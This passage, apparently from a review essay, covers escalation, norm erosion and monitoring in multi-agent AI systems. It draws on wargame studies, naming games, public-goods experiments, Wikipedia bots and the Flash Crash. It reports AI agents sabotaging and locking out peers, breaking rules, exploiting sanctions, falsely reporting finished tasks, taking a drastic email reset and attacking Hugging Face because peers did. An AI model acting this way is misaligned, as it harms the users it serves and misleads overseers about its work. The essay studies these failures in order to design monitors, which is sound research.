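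An influential earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), also found sudden jumps in escalation. Eight agents governed fictional countries for 14 simulated days. In each simulation, all eight ran on the same model, which was GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat or GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. The agents chose among 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

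Every model escalated at the start, even when the story began without a conflict, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. Without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In some runs the score jumped by more than 50% in a single turn, most often with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and much less often with Claude 2.0.

The size of these jumps depends partly on the scoring. A nuclear attack scores 60 points, so one attack by one of the eight countries adds 7.5 points to the average, which would take a fairly calm group from 10 to 17.5. Rivera and colleagues judged the jumps hard to predict from reading the runs, and did not report testing a forecasting method. A monitor with access to the agents' private reasoning might have predicted them better.

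The 2024 models are out of date, but newer ones have also been tested. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models and found that better reasoning did not reduce it.

Whether escalation looks gradual or sudden also depends on which actions are available. Chupilkin's agents could only attack or do nothing, so every conflict had to be sudden. Anthropic's agents could do anything a programmer can do on a computer, and their conflicts passed through several stages before a lockout. This is encouraging for monitoring, since most agents in real use also have many small actions available. But they often have a few drastic ones too, and Payne's games show that an agent can go straight to those.

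### Prompts, role-play and artificial settings

A common objection is that the prompts create the conflict. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with small changes. They used one model, Mistral-7B, which is much smaller than the original models and has less safety training, and ran each version ten times. In one version, each agent had to write its thoughts on de-escalation before acting. The instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 and reduced the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76.

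Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, reduced the score by up to 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

Elbaum and Panter's result shows that a model's level of escalation can change with the prompt. Even with the de-escalation prompt, however, the average score rose over the 14 days and ended at 6.5, compared with 11.1 without it. They also didn't measure whether the calmer agents still achieved their countries' goals, and an operator who needs those goals met might remove the de-escalation sentence.

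Rivera and colleagues had already acknowledged that specific prompts or further training could have made the agents safer or more aggressive. They presented their study as a proof of concept and expected that real users would also give models goals and historical background.

Chupilkin answers the objection differently, arguing that there is no natural set of all possible prompts to sample from and that even a small change of wording can turn the game into a different one. Chupilkin instead tests whether a change to the game has the same effect on different models, and it largely does. A third agent and a known ending increased war for all four models, and messages reduced it for three. The fourth, Sonnet, had no baseline wars to reduce. This is a good defence of the comparisons between versions, but it doesn't support using the 65% baseline rate to estimate how often agents would attack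 in any other setting.

A related doubt is that Payne's models may have been role-playing Cold War stories from their training data, especially as their instructions describe one leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, and that the same texts led to very different behaviour in different models.

The games' stories and rules didn't dictate everything the models did, but they did push toward nuclear use, and at least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. The first-strike scenario includes the line "success requires decisive nuclear action", and in every scenario the side that chooses the more severe action generally gains territory. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, but a concession would usually have meant losing territory.

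These objections are weaker against Anthropic's experiment, in which agents sabotaged one another during an ordinary programming job, without a war story, assigned personalities or points for aggression. The situation was still artificial. Three users gave contradictory orders for the same program, each agent had enough control of the machine to shut the others out, and nobody checked on them for four hours. Companies can avoid each of these conditions, although the behaviour that inspired the test suggests that they don't always.

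## Experiments on how groups abandon a shared rule

People follow a shared rule partly because they expect others to follow it, and partly because they lose something by breaking it. Expectation alone can sustain a convention, such as driving on the right, because anyone who ignores it fails to coordinate with everyone else. A norm, such as taking only a fair share of the fish in a lake, usually needs sanctions as well, because people can gain by breaking it. A group can therefore lose a rule in two ways, both of which researchers have deliberately produced in experiments: violations become what people expect, or punishment provokes so much revenge that members stop punishing.

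### A committed minority among people

For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and each person typed a name for it. Both earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own pair's choices and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name, whatever their partners did.

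Critical mass is the smallest share of committed members that can overturn an established convention. In five of the groups, confederates made up less than 25%, and the old name survived. On average, only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the last round. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25% to 31%, and between 72% and 100% of the other participants adopted the new name. In one case, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success. The largest minority that failed was 21%, so the threshold in these groups was probably between 21% and 25%.

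The researchers' model shows why there is a threshold. It assumes that people use whichever name was more common in their last 12 or so encounters. Before anyone has switched, the chance that more than half of someone's last 12 partners were committed to the new name is about 0.07% if 15% of the group is committed, and about 1.4% if 25% is. Everyone who switches then exposes others to the new name, so above some point switching reinforces itself, much like retaliation with a loop gain above 1.

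With memories of this length, the model correctly predicted 80% of participants' choices and put the threshold at 24.3% in large groups. Longer memories raise the threshold because a run of unusual partners counts for less. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure, and that people attached to an old convention may resist longer.

### The same test with AI agents

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with language models. In the critical-mass tests, paired agents chose between Q and M, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt listed its last few encounters but didn't mention a wider group. The researchers started each group in full agreement on one letter, then added agents that always chose the other.

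| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Critical mass therefore depends on the model and on which convention is in place. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, but held on to M until 42% of the group opposed it. The low figures for Llama 3 may partly reflect its larger groups and its agents' shorter memory, which covered three encounters instead of five. All four models are now old, so the exact percentages matter less than how widely they vary.

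Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed which letter was fragile. With no history, Llama 3.1 chose each letter about half the time, yet all 40 of its groups that started without a convention settled on M. The preference came from how the model responded to past encounters. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

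Neither letter is better than the other, so nothing bad happens when a group switches. Many changes of convention among working agents, such as a new format for file names, are also harmless, so a detector that flagged every change would mostly raise false alarms. Whether a change is harmful depends on what the new convention allows.

### Larger groups and a third option

The critical mass in a group of 24 is a poor guide to the critical mass in a group of thousands. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied which convention a group settles on as it grows, though not how many agents it takes to overturn one. When agents choose between two options and remember up to five encounters, each agent has only 1,365 possible memories. The researchers recorded each model's response to each possible memory, so they could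 simulate groups of about 10,000 agents without calling the model again.

Groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between one pair of words settled on the favoured word in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. With another pair, single Llama 3.1 agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. A developer who tests three agents may therefore see a different convention from the one a thousand agents will adopt.

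Most of the same team measured critical mass in *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). In small groups, the critical mass can vary a lot from run to run. As the group grows, it may rise or fall before settling at a fixed share of the population. The paper calculates this share for every pair among eight words for emotions, using four open models.

In large groups of DeepSeek agents, a committed minority of 3% could move everyone from one word to another, but moving them back took more than 63%. For another pair of words, the thresholds in the two directions were 21% and 29%. Some changes needed no committed agents, and others were impossible with any number of them.

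These differences allow a detour. Suppose a direct change from A to B needs 40% of the agents, but A to C needs 10% and C to B needs 15%. A committed group of 15% can then reach B by first moving everyone to C. In some cases, a detour made it possible to achieve a change that no direct attempt could. But most detours don't help. In one analysis in *Indirect tipping*, the two steps together needed fewer committed agents than the direct change in under 10% of cases. In another, the figure was 12% to 23%, depending on the model.

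The third convention can also lower the critical mass needed to move from A to B without anyone promoting it. Giving agents C as an additional option did this in 15% to 40% of combinations, and the best choice of C helped most where the direct change was hardest. In other combinations, adding C made the change harder.

A harmless change of convention could therefore be the first step toward a harmful one. A few conventions served as the intermediate step in a large share of the easy indirect routes, so a monitor could watch those most closely. The calculations assume identical agents who all meet one another at random and gain equally from every convention, but rules that matter in practice usually benefit some agents more than others.

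How long a minority keeps trying may matter as much as its size. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates committed agents who move around a network and meet new neighbours. In many settings these agents always won eventually, and they won faster when they moved more. If real groups behave like this, a convention that survives a short test may still be slowly collapsing.

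### When a peer breaks the rule

In the naming games, agents follow others because they score points for matching them. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, tested whether news of a violation is enough to make agents follow without such a reward. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash worked on software repairs that they could not complete without breaking an explicit rule. Some agents heard nothing about their peers. Others heard that another agent had broken the rule and had either received no penalty or had its change blocked and reversed. A final group was falsely told that a person had given permission.

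Among these models, false permission led more agents to break the rule than news of a peer's violation did. Three agents broke it in the 52 runs with a false permission. Two were Sol agents, and the third was a Gemini agent that undid its change one step later. No agent broke the rule in the 104 runs with news of a peer's violation, whether or not the peer was punished.

That result is weaker than it looks as evidence that violations don't spread, and agents in a real incident did cite their peers. In 74 of the 104 runs, the instructions explicitly stated that a peer's behaviour does not give an agent permission to do the same. The other 30 runs are too few to rule out a true violation rate of up to about 10%. Each agent also heard of only one violation, whereas participants in the naming games met the new convention repeatedly.

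News of a violation may even have made one model, Fable, more likely to report the problem, though the samples were small. When its instructions left out the warning about peers, Fable asked a person to intervene in 0 of 7 runs with no news of a violation, 2 of 7 with news of an unpunished violation, and 4 of 7 with news of a punished one.

Zhang also let teams of three agents share a message board. When one agent posted a diagnosis, the others usually checked the files themselves before acting on it. This habit could slow the spread of a bad practice that is based on a mistake, but it probably wouldn't slow the spread of one that works.

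### When punishment provokes revenge

Economists study sanctions with the public-goods game. In a typical version, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But if one player keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything, that player ends up with 44 and the others with 24.

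A free rider therefore gains 12 tokens compared with full cooperation. A sanction that costs them 24 tokens removes this gain only if it follows at least half of the violations. Many experiments have found that cooperation rises when players can pay to punish each other, but in most of them the punished player can't strike back directly.

In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), players could punish each other after seeing what everyone had contributed, and those who were punished could then punish in return. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment. According to the 2004 working paper, cooperation declined both in groups that stayed together and in groups that the experimenter reshuffled.

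Fear of revenge caused much of the decline in enforcement. Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011), in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, let punishment continue for as many stages as the players wanted, with few restrictions on who could punish whom. Players saw the danger of feuds and adopted strategies that kept them from breaking out. An observer who waited for open feuding could therefore see very little of it while fewer and fewer players enforced the rule.

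People also punish those who contribute more than they do, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter compared 16 groups of participants around the world in 2008 and found that the amount of such punishment differed greatly between societies. Where it was common, sanctions were less effective at raising cooperation. The experiment had no separate stage for retaliation, so some players may have punished high contributors in revenge for sanctions they suspected them of imposing earlier.

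Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) found no antisocial punishment in the first stage of a game with many possible punishment stages. They conclude that antisocial punishment in ordinary one-stage experiments is mostly retaliation in advance, by players who expect to be punished and will have no later chance to respond.

Disagreement about the rule makes feuds more likely. In *Normative conflicts and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening gave players different benefits from the common pot, so that equal contributions and equal earnings were both plausible standards of fairness. Punishment was much more likely to start a feud than when everyone benefited equally. AI agents whose users have given them conflicting instructions may be in a similar position, since each can regard the other as at fault.

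Andrighetto and colleagues found no sign that counter-punishment, in which players take revenge on those who punished them, lowered cooperation when players kept the same visible identities throughout. Contributions and earnings were higher whenever players could communicate, with or without counter-punishment. However, the comparison with games that had no counter-punishment relied on results from earlier experiments.

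AI agents may fail differently from people here. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had language models of several sizes play a public-goods game in which they could punish one another. The option to punish slightly lowered contributions, and agents punished high contributors more. But the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was close to zero, between −0.13 and 0.12. Punishment failed because it fell on the wrong agents, not because agents retaliated. Anthropic's agents did respond to sabotage with sabotage, so the absence of retaliation in this game may not carry over to agents working with tools.

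Some agents avoid sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studied public-goods games in which AI agents could punish or reward each other. According to *PAVE* (2026), reasoning models systematically joined the group without sanctions and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group with sanctions and cooperated.

### What could show erosion early

| Measure | Possible early sign | Tested as a predictor in the work described so far? |
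|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Rises as new agents join in | Only in simulations, as the number of cheaters |
| Share of agents committed to breaking the rule | Approaches critical mass | Yes, where researchers set the share themselves |
| Share of violations sanctioned | Falls | No |
| Share of sanctions answered by reprisal | Rises | No |
| What agents expect others to do and approve of | Expected compliance falls | No |

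The share of committed members is the best-supported measure, but an observer outside the laboratory has to infer who is committed, and the violation rate alone isn't enough to do that. If 21% of a group is committed and 6% of the others have switched, about 26% of all choices break the convention, and the convention may still hold. A group with 25% committed members and no converts yet has almost the same violation rate, but it may be about to abandon the convention. It would help to count how many agents are breaking the rule for the first time and how many later return to it.

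*Emergence World* (2026) includes a simulated world with agents built on several companies' models. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 explicit violations there. The total can therefore mislead, since a rise could mean that those two agents were getting worse while the others still followed the rules. The two Claude agents committed 3 violations in 8,168 actions, compared with none in a world of only Claude agents, but 3 is too few to show that being with other models' agents changed their behavior.

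The share of violations that are sanctioned might fall before the violation rate rises. In the example with a 24-token sanction, free-riding becomes profitable once fewer than half of violations are punished, but players need time to notice. Reprisals should be measured as a share of sanctions, because their number can fall as the norm weakens. Suppose 100 violations lead to 80 sanctions, and 8 of those provoke reprisals. If players later become afraid to punish and impose only 20 sanctions, 6 of which provoke reprisals, the number of reprisals has fallen even though the risk of punishing has tripled, from 10% to 30%.

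More sanctions can be a bad sign. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement systems to gain an advantage over competitors, without being instructed or trained to. Better-designed systems resisted this. An observer would need to check whether sanctions fall on agents that broke the rule.

An agent's expectations could change before its behaviour does, since it may keep following a rule for a while after it stops expecting others to. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that studies of AI societies should measure what agents expect others to do and to approve of. Developers could question copies of their agents about these expectations during a run, although the answers might not match what the agents go on to do.

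All of these measures depend on seeing the violations. *Norms at a Price* (2026) predicts that norms will erode where agents interact most and are observed least. If this theoretical argument is right, the violation rate in well-monitored channels will stay low after norms have begun to erode elsewhere. The experiments also don't show when a lost norm can no longer be restored. *PAVE* notes that earlier studies of sanctions among AI agents did not test whether compliance recovers after enforcement is withdrawn partway through a run.

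## Records of automated systems in operation

Field records show what automated systems do in ordinary use, because nobody arranged the conflicts in them. But the same log can support opposite conclusions, as in the dispute over whether Wikipedia's bots were fighting or doing routine maintenance when they undid one another's edits.

### Wikipedia's bots

Tsvetkova and colleagues studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia over its first ten years. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reversed other bots' edits 105 times, while the average person reversed other people's edits 3 times. But bots make far more edits than people, and about 0.2% of bots' edits reversed another bot, compared with about 8% of people's edits that reversed another person.

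The stronger evidence of fighting was that bots seemed to respond to one another. For each pair, the researchers kept a running score, adding 1 when the first bot reversed the second and subtracting 1 when the second reversed the first. The score rises steadily if only the first bot does the reversing, but fluctuates near zero if both do. In 46% of the English bot pairs, each bot had reversed the other at least once, compared with 9% of human pairs.

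Geiger and Halfaker instead looked at individual articles. They found 561,936 reversals between bots in the articles of seven language editions up to 2016. In 93.9% of these, the reversed bot never reversed the other bot on the same article. This is compatible with Tsvetkova and colleagues' finding, because their score combined all articles. Two bots can each reverse the other on different articles without either responding to the other, and the combined score made these reversals look mutual.

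In February 2009, for example, somebody added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and Xqbot updated an old link to point to the new title. Seven months later, somebody else removed the spaces, and DarknessBot pointed the link back. The log shows DarknessBot reversing Xqbot, but the two bots were running the same code for the same purpose. The disagreement was between the people who changed the title. Repairs like this and similar work on links between language editions account for 95.8% of the reversals that Geiger and Halfaker found.

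A large number of reversals can also come from a single planned job. In March 2013, Addbot reversed 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days. Wikipedia's bot approvals group had approved Addbot's task of removing links that a new central database had made redundant.

Geiger and Halfaker then tried a stricter rule, counting only reversals made within 180 days of the original edit, in exchanges where the two bots reversed each other on the same article. By their figures, 30,642 reversals met this rule, and 3,007 of those were known fights, had "revert" in the edit summary, or remained unexplained. Even if all 3,007 were fights, an alarm based on this rule would have a precision of about 10%. To separate fights from housekeeping, they had to learn what each bot was for and write more than 60 search patterns for the edit summaries.

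Geiger and Halfaker were both experienced Wikipedians who had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, so they may have read the bots' behaviour charitably, but they published their code and samples for others to check. Tsvetkova and colleagues had traced most of the disagreement to bots that maintain links between languages, and they believed it had ended once the central database took over that work in 2013. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether mutual undoing counts as fighting, and the detailed cases support Geiger and Halfaker. Mutual undoing in a log justifies a closer look but is not by itself evidence of conflict.

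Some of the fights were real, however, and one had a cause that could easily recur with AI agents. An administrator told Cydebot to move pages into a renamed category, but forgot to update a separate page that RussBot relied on. Both bots followed their instructions correctly, so RussBot moved the pages back and Cydebot moved them again.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Wikipedia bots share a goal, as one of the researchers who studied them points out in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*, but trading programs compete. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated, and MarketWatch's *SEC,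 CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives an edited summary of their report.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and avoid holding large positions. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. The price fell 3% in those four minutes. Trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster.

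Under the 9% rule, the program could sell another 90 contracts for every 1,000 that other traders exchanged among themselves. If each contract it sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading in total, its own sales were enough to keep its selling rate rising. That threshold is a loop gain of 1 (0.09 × 11.1 = 1), and reaching it required no hostility from anyone. The total volume isn't enough to determine whether the gain was that high, because much of the trading had other causes.

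By 2:45:13, the fast traders were mostly trading with one another. In the next 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 net. The price fell a further 1.7%, and outstanding buy orders shrank to less than 1% of the morning's level. Because volume stayed high when hardly any lasting buyers remained, a monitor that used heavy trading as a sign of a healthy market would have given a badly misleading reading.

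The same fund had made another very large sale within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold 75,000 in about 20 minutes. A rule that slows selling when the price falls works like the restraint in Richardson's equations, so its absence on 6 May probably mattered. But the market was also under unusual stress that day, so the comparison is only suggestive.

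*The Flash Crash*, which draws on detailed trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, because they traded just as they had on the three days before. This fits the account given by regulators, who stressed how different programs affected one another. A monitor that looked for unusual behaviour in each fast trader separately would have found little, since the traders were following the same rules as before in a changed market.

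### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28, the exchange's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), the head of the exchange's parent company, testified to the US Senate that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of 1,100 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained. Without new buyers, another half-second of selling at that rate could have filled them all, and no person could have reacted in that time. When trading resumed, the price rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

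CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets. The regulators also judged that a pause could be effective because it gives people time to reassess and programs time to reset. The timing supports this view, but a single crash can't show what would have happened without the pause. Buyers might have returned anyway once prices were low enough.

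The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and roughly 40,000 afterwards, while prices were rising. The original selling pressure therefore continued during the recovery, but the rest of the market responded to it differently, as one would expect if the pause broke a feedback loop.

Pauses also made matters worse that afternoon. In the market for individual shares, many firms' trading programs stopped automatically when prices moved too far. Staff then had to decide whether the prices were real and whether it was safe to continue, and a significant number of firms withdrew completely. Sell orders kept arriving with few buyers left, and some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The pause in the E-Mini market had stopped everyone at once, but these separate pauses removed buyers while sellers remained active. An operator who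 pauses only some of a group of AI agents could cause a similar problem, for example by stopping the agents that repair damage before the ones that cause it.

That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 p.m. level. Sales at half the earlier price did not meet that threshold and could not be undone. The exchanges' decision after the crash therefore determined which losses were irreversible.

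### A disputed warning: order-flow toxicity

In *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2011) proposed a measure, VPIN (volume-synchronized probability of informed trading), that they believed had given warning of the crash. Firms that offer to trade with anyone lose money on orders from traders who know more than they do. Traders call these orders toxic, and when toxicity is high, the firms may withdraw and leave the market without buyers. VPIN estimates toxicity from how one-sided trading is.

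VPIN divides trading into blocks of equal volume, about 40,000 E-Mini contracts each, or one fiftieth of an average day. The original version counts all contracts traded in a minute as purchases if the price rose and as sales if it fell. A block with 28,000 purchases and 12,000 sales has an imbalance of 16,000/40,000 = 0.4, and VPIN is the average imbalance over recent blocks. Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN was in the top 10% of its range by 11:55 a.m. on the day of the crash and at its highest level ever by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the fund began to sell.

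Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from the exchange's full transaction records. They confirmed that it rose on 6 May, from below 0.40 to about 0.53 just before the crash. But it had been higher on 26 earlier days since January 2008, and it reached its record high only after the crash. An alarm set at 0.53 would have gone off on 27 days up to and including 6 May, only one of which had a flash crash, so its precision would have been less than 4%. This calculation may undercount useful warnings, because some of the other days may have brought turmoil that deserved one. It also favours VPIN by using a threshold that nobody could have known to choose beforehand.

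An alarm set at the top 10% of VPIN readings can go off on more than 10% of days, because VPIN produces about 50 values a day and a single high one is enough to trigger it. *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013), a paper critical of VPIN, shows that a newer version passed its own 90% level on 16.2% of trading days, or about 41 days a year, and its 99% level on about 8 days a year. Any monitor that checks a group of agents many times a day will have the same problem, so its designers should count the days with an alarm rather than the share of readings that are high.

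The critics' deeper objection is that VPIN rises whenever trading is busy, even if buying and selling are balanced. This happens because busy trading fills a block in fewer minutes, and each minute's volume counts entirely as buying or entirely as selling. If a coin toss decides the direction of each minute and every minute has the same volume, the average imbalance is about 0.20 for a block that takes sixteen minutes to fill, 0.375 for one that takes four, and always 1 for one that fills within a single minute.

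Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in a reply also called *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, wrote that the critique attacked "a methodology we do not advocate". They maintained that VPIN stayed above its 99% level for more than an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko answered that they had tested both versions of VPIN, which stood at only the 95.3% and 78.7% levels an hour before the crash.

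The two sides also disagree about what counts as a fair test. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, present VPIN as a useful indicator of how volatile prices will soon be. Andersen and Bondarenko accept that VPIN is correlated with later volatility, but point out that volatile markets tend to stay volatile, so almost any measure of current volatility will also predict future volatility. They argue that VPIN has to add predictive power beyond simpler measures, and they find that it doesn't.

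One such measure is the VIX, an index of the price swings that traders expect over the next month. At 2 p.m. on the day of the crash, the VIX was near its 99% level relative to its recent average, while the newer VPIN was at about 80%. A later study using more accurate trade data, *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals*, found that VPIN distinguishes purchases from sales less accurately than a standard rule. On this evidence the critics have the better case, because VPIN was high before the crash but was high too often to be a useful alarm.

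### A disputed warning: the branching ratio

The other proposed measure is the branching ratio, here the average number of further price changes that each price change directly triggers. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying Reflexivity in Financial Markets*, fitted a Hawkes model to E-Mini prices from 1998 to 2010. They estimated that the ratio rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7, which suggested the market was moving closer to the point where activity sustains itself.

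Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical Reflexivity in Financial Markets*, analysed the same market and found a ratio close to 1 in every period from 1998 to 2011. They allowed for much slower responses, some of them days after the original price change. A model that leaves out slow responses underestimates the ratio. If the true ratio is 1 and the model counts only the fastest 60% of responses, its estimate will be about 0.6. As trading speeds up, the model counts more of the responses, so the estimate rises even if the true ratio stays the same.

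In a 2015 reply, Filimonov and Sornette showed that a fitted model can also overestimate the branching ratio. They simulated independent events whose average rate changed from time to time. The true branching ratio was 0, but the fitted value was near 1. A group of AI agents that are all busier in the mornings could therefore appear to be on the verge of endless retaliation without ever responding to one another. The dispute leaves the branching ratio unproven as a warning sign. If Hardiman and colleagues are right, the ratio was always near 1 and could not have distinguished 6 May from any other day.

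### AI agents outside the laboratory

Records of AI agents in real use are newer and much less extensive. For *Agents of Chaos*, in February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to a chat server. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

One agent, Ash, took a drastic step during a polite conversation, so a monitor that tracked hostility would not have flagged it. A researcher who was not Ash's owner confided a secret to it and later asked it to delete the email that contained the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails and eventually proposed resetting its whole email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher approved this twice. Ash carried out the reset and lost access to its mail, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

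Another agent kept answering emails it had already answered because it had no rule for when to stop. If a similar agent had been on the other end, the two could have continued indefinitely. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. A monitor should therefore check the system itself as well as the agents' messages. Shapira and colleagues deliberately provoked such failures to show that they exist, not to estimate how common they are.

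The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents offers a rare view of agents' reasoning during a real incident. According to Anderson, at least one agent reasoned that it should continue the attack because of "peers doing it". This looks like norm erosion, which a count of violations alone would not have revealed.

It is unclear how much the agents' peers influenced them. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the hidden message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that learned what their peers were doing may therefore have been the ones most likely to keep cheating anyway. Zhang's experiment with software repairs avoided this problem by choosing which agents heard of a peer's violation. None of them followed it, but they had not already begun to cheat.

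### Speed and missing cases

Field records are at their best as evidence of speed, which determines who or what can step in.

| Case | Speed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | 41 back-and-forth reversals in two and a half years | A Wikipedia user raised it and the developer fixed it |
| AnomieBOT and CyberBot II | 41 reversals on one article in four days | Users complained and the developer switched one bot off |
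| E-Mini contracts on 6 May 2010 | A fall of more than 5% in four and a half minutes | Prices turned after an automatic pause |
| Individual shares on 6 May 2010 | Extreme prices for about 20 minutes | Traders checked their data and returned |

The records are much weaker on escalations that died out, because people rarely investigate them. In the year before the Flash Crash, traders carried out only two other one-day E-Mini sales as large as the fund's, and neither led to a comparable crash. With one crash in three such sales, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying risk runs from about 1% to 91%. The true uncertainty is even greater, since researchers looked for similar sales only because there had been a crash.

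Wikipedia is unusual in keeping every edit, including the hundreds of thousands of reversals that drew no reply. An operator of AI agents who keeps equally complete logs can work out what share of hostile acts lead to a longer conflict, which is impossible from reports of serious incidents alone.

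## Forecasts of hostility in human conversations and between states

Wikipedia's editors discuss changes to articles on talk pages, and the site keeps those discussions as completely as the edits. Since 2018, researchers have used the discussions to build programs that forecast whether a civil discussion will end in a personal attack. Monitoring AI agents would be a similar task, since a program would also have to update its forecast after every message without knowing how many will follow.

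Forecasting an attack is much harder than recognising one. In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) trained BART, a small language model, on Wikipedia discussions, half of which ended in an attack. The model classified 95.5% of them correctly when it was given the final comment, where any attack occurred, but 65.4% when it was given only the civil comments before it. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

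### Paired conversations

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced the task in *Conversations Gone Awry*. Only about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial, so they used an automatic toxicity score to find likely attacks among about 50 million talk-page conversations, then asked crowd workers to check them. They counted a conversation as ending in an attack only if all three workers who read it agreed. They paired each of these with a civil conversation from the same talk page, as close in time as possible, for a total of 1,270 conversations. Pairing prevents a program from scoring well just by learning that people argue more about politics or religion.

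*Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) expanded the Wikipedia set to 4,188 conversations and added 6,842 from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. A Reddit conversation counts as hostile if a moderator removed a comment under the rule "Don't be rude or hostile to other users." Each hostile conversation is paired with another under the same original post. Nobody checked that the earlier comments were civil, so some of these conversations may have turned hostile well before the removed comment.

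These datasets pair conversations so that half end in an attack, which makes precision look far better than it would be in real use. The most accurate model in a 2025 comparison caught 76.1% of the attacks in Reddit conversations and raised a false alarm in 34.2% of civil ones. With equal numbers of each, about 69% of its warnings are right (76.1/(76.1 + 34.2)). If 100 out of 10,000 conversations ended in an attack, the same model would catch 76 of them and raise about 3,390 false alarms, so only 2.2% of its warnings would be right. Its false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.8% for half of its warnings to be right.

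Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledge this limitation and note that a stricter alarm threshold would suit rare events. But pairing may also exaggerate the false alarm rate. The civil conversations come from pages and posts where somebody else was attacked, so they are probably more heated than most. A deployed program could also take the topic into account. Measuring its precision would require testing it on unselected conversations.

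### From politeness to language models

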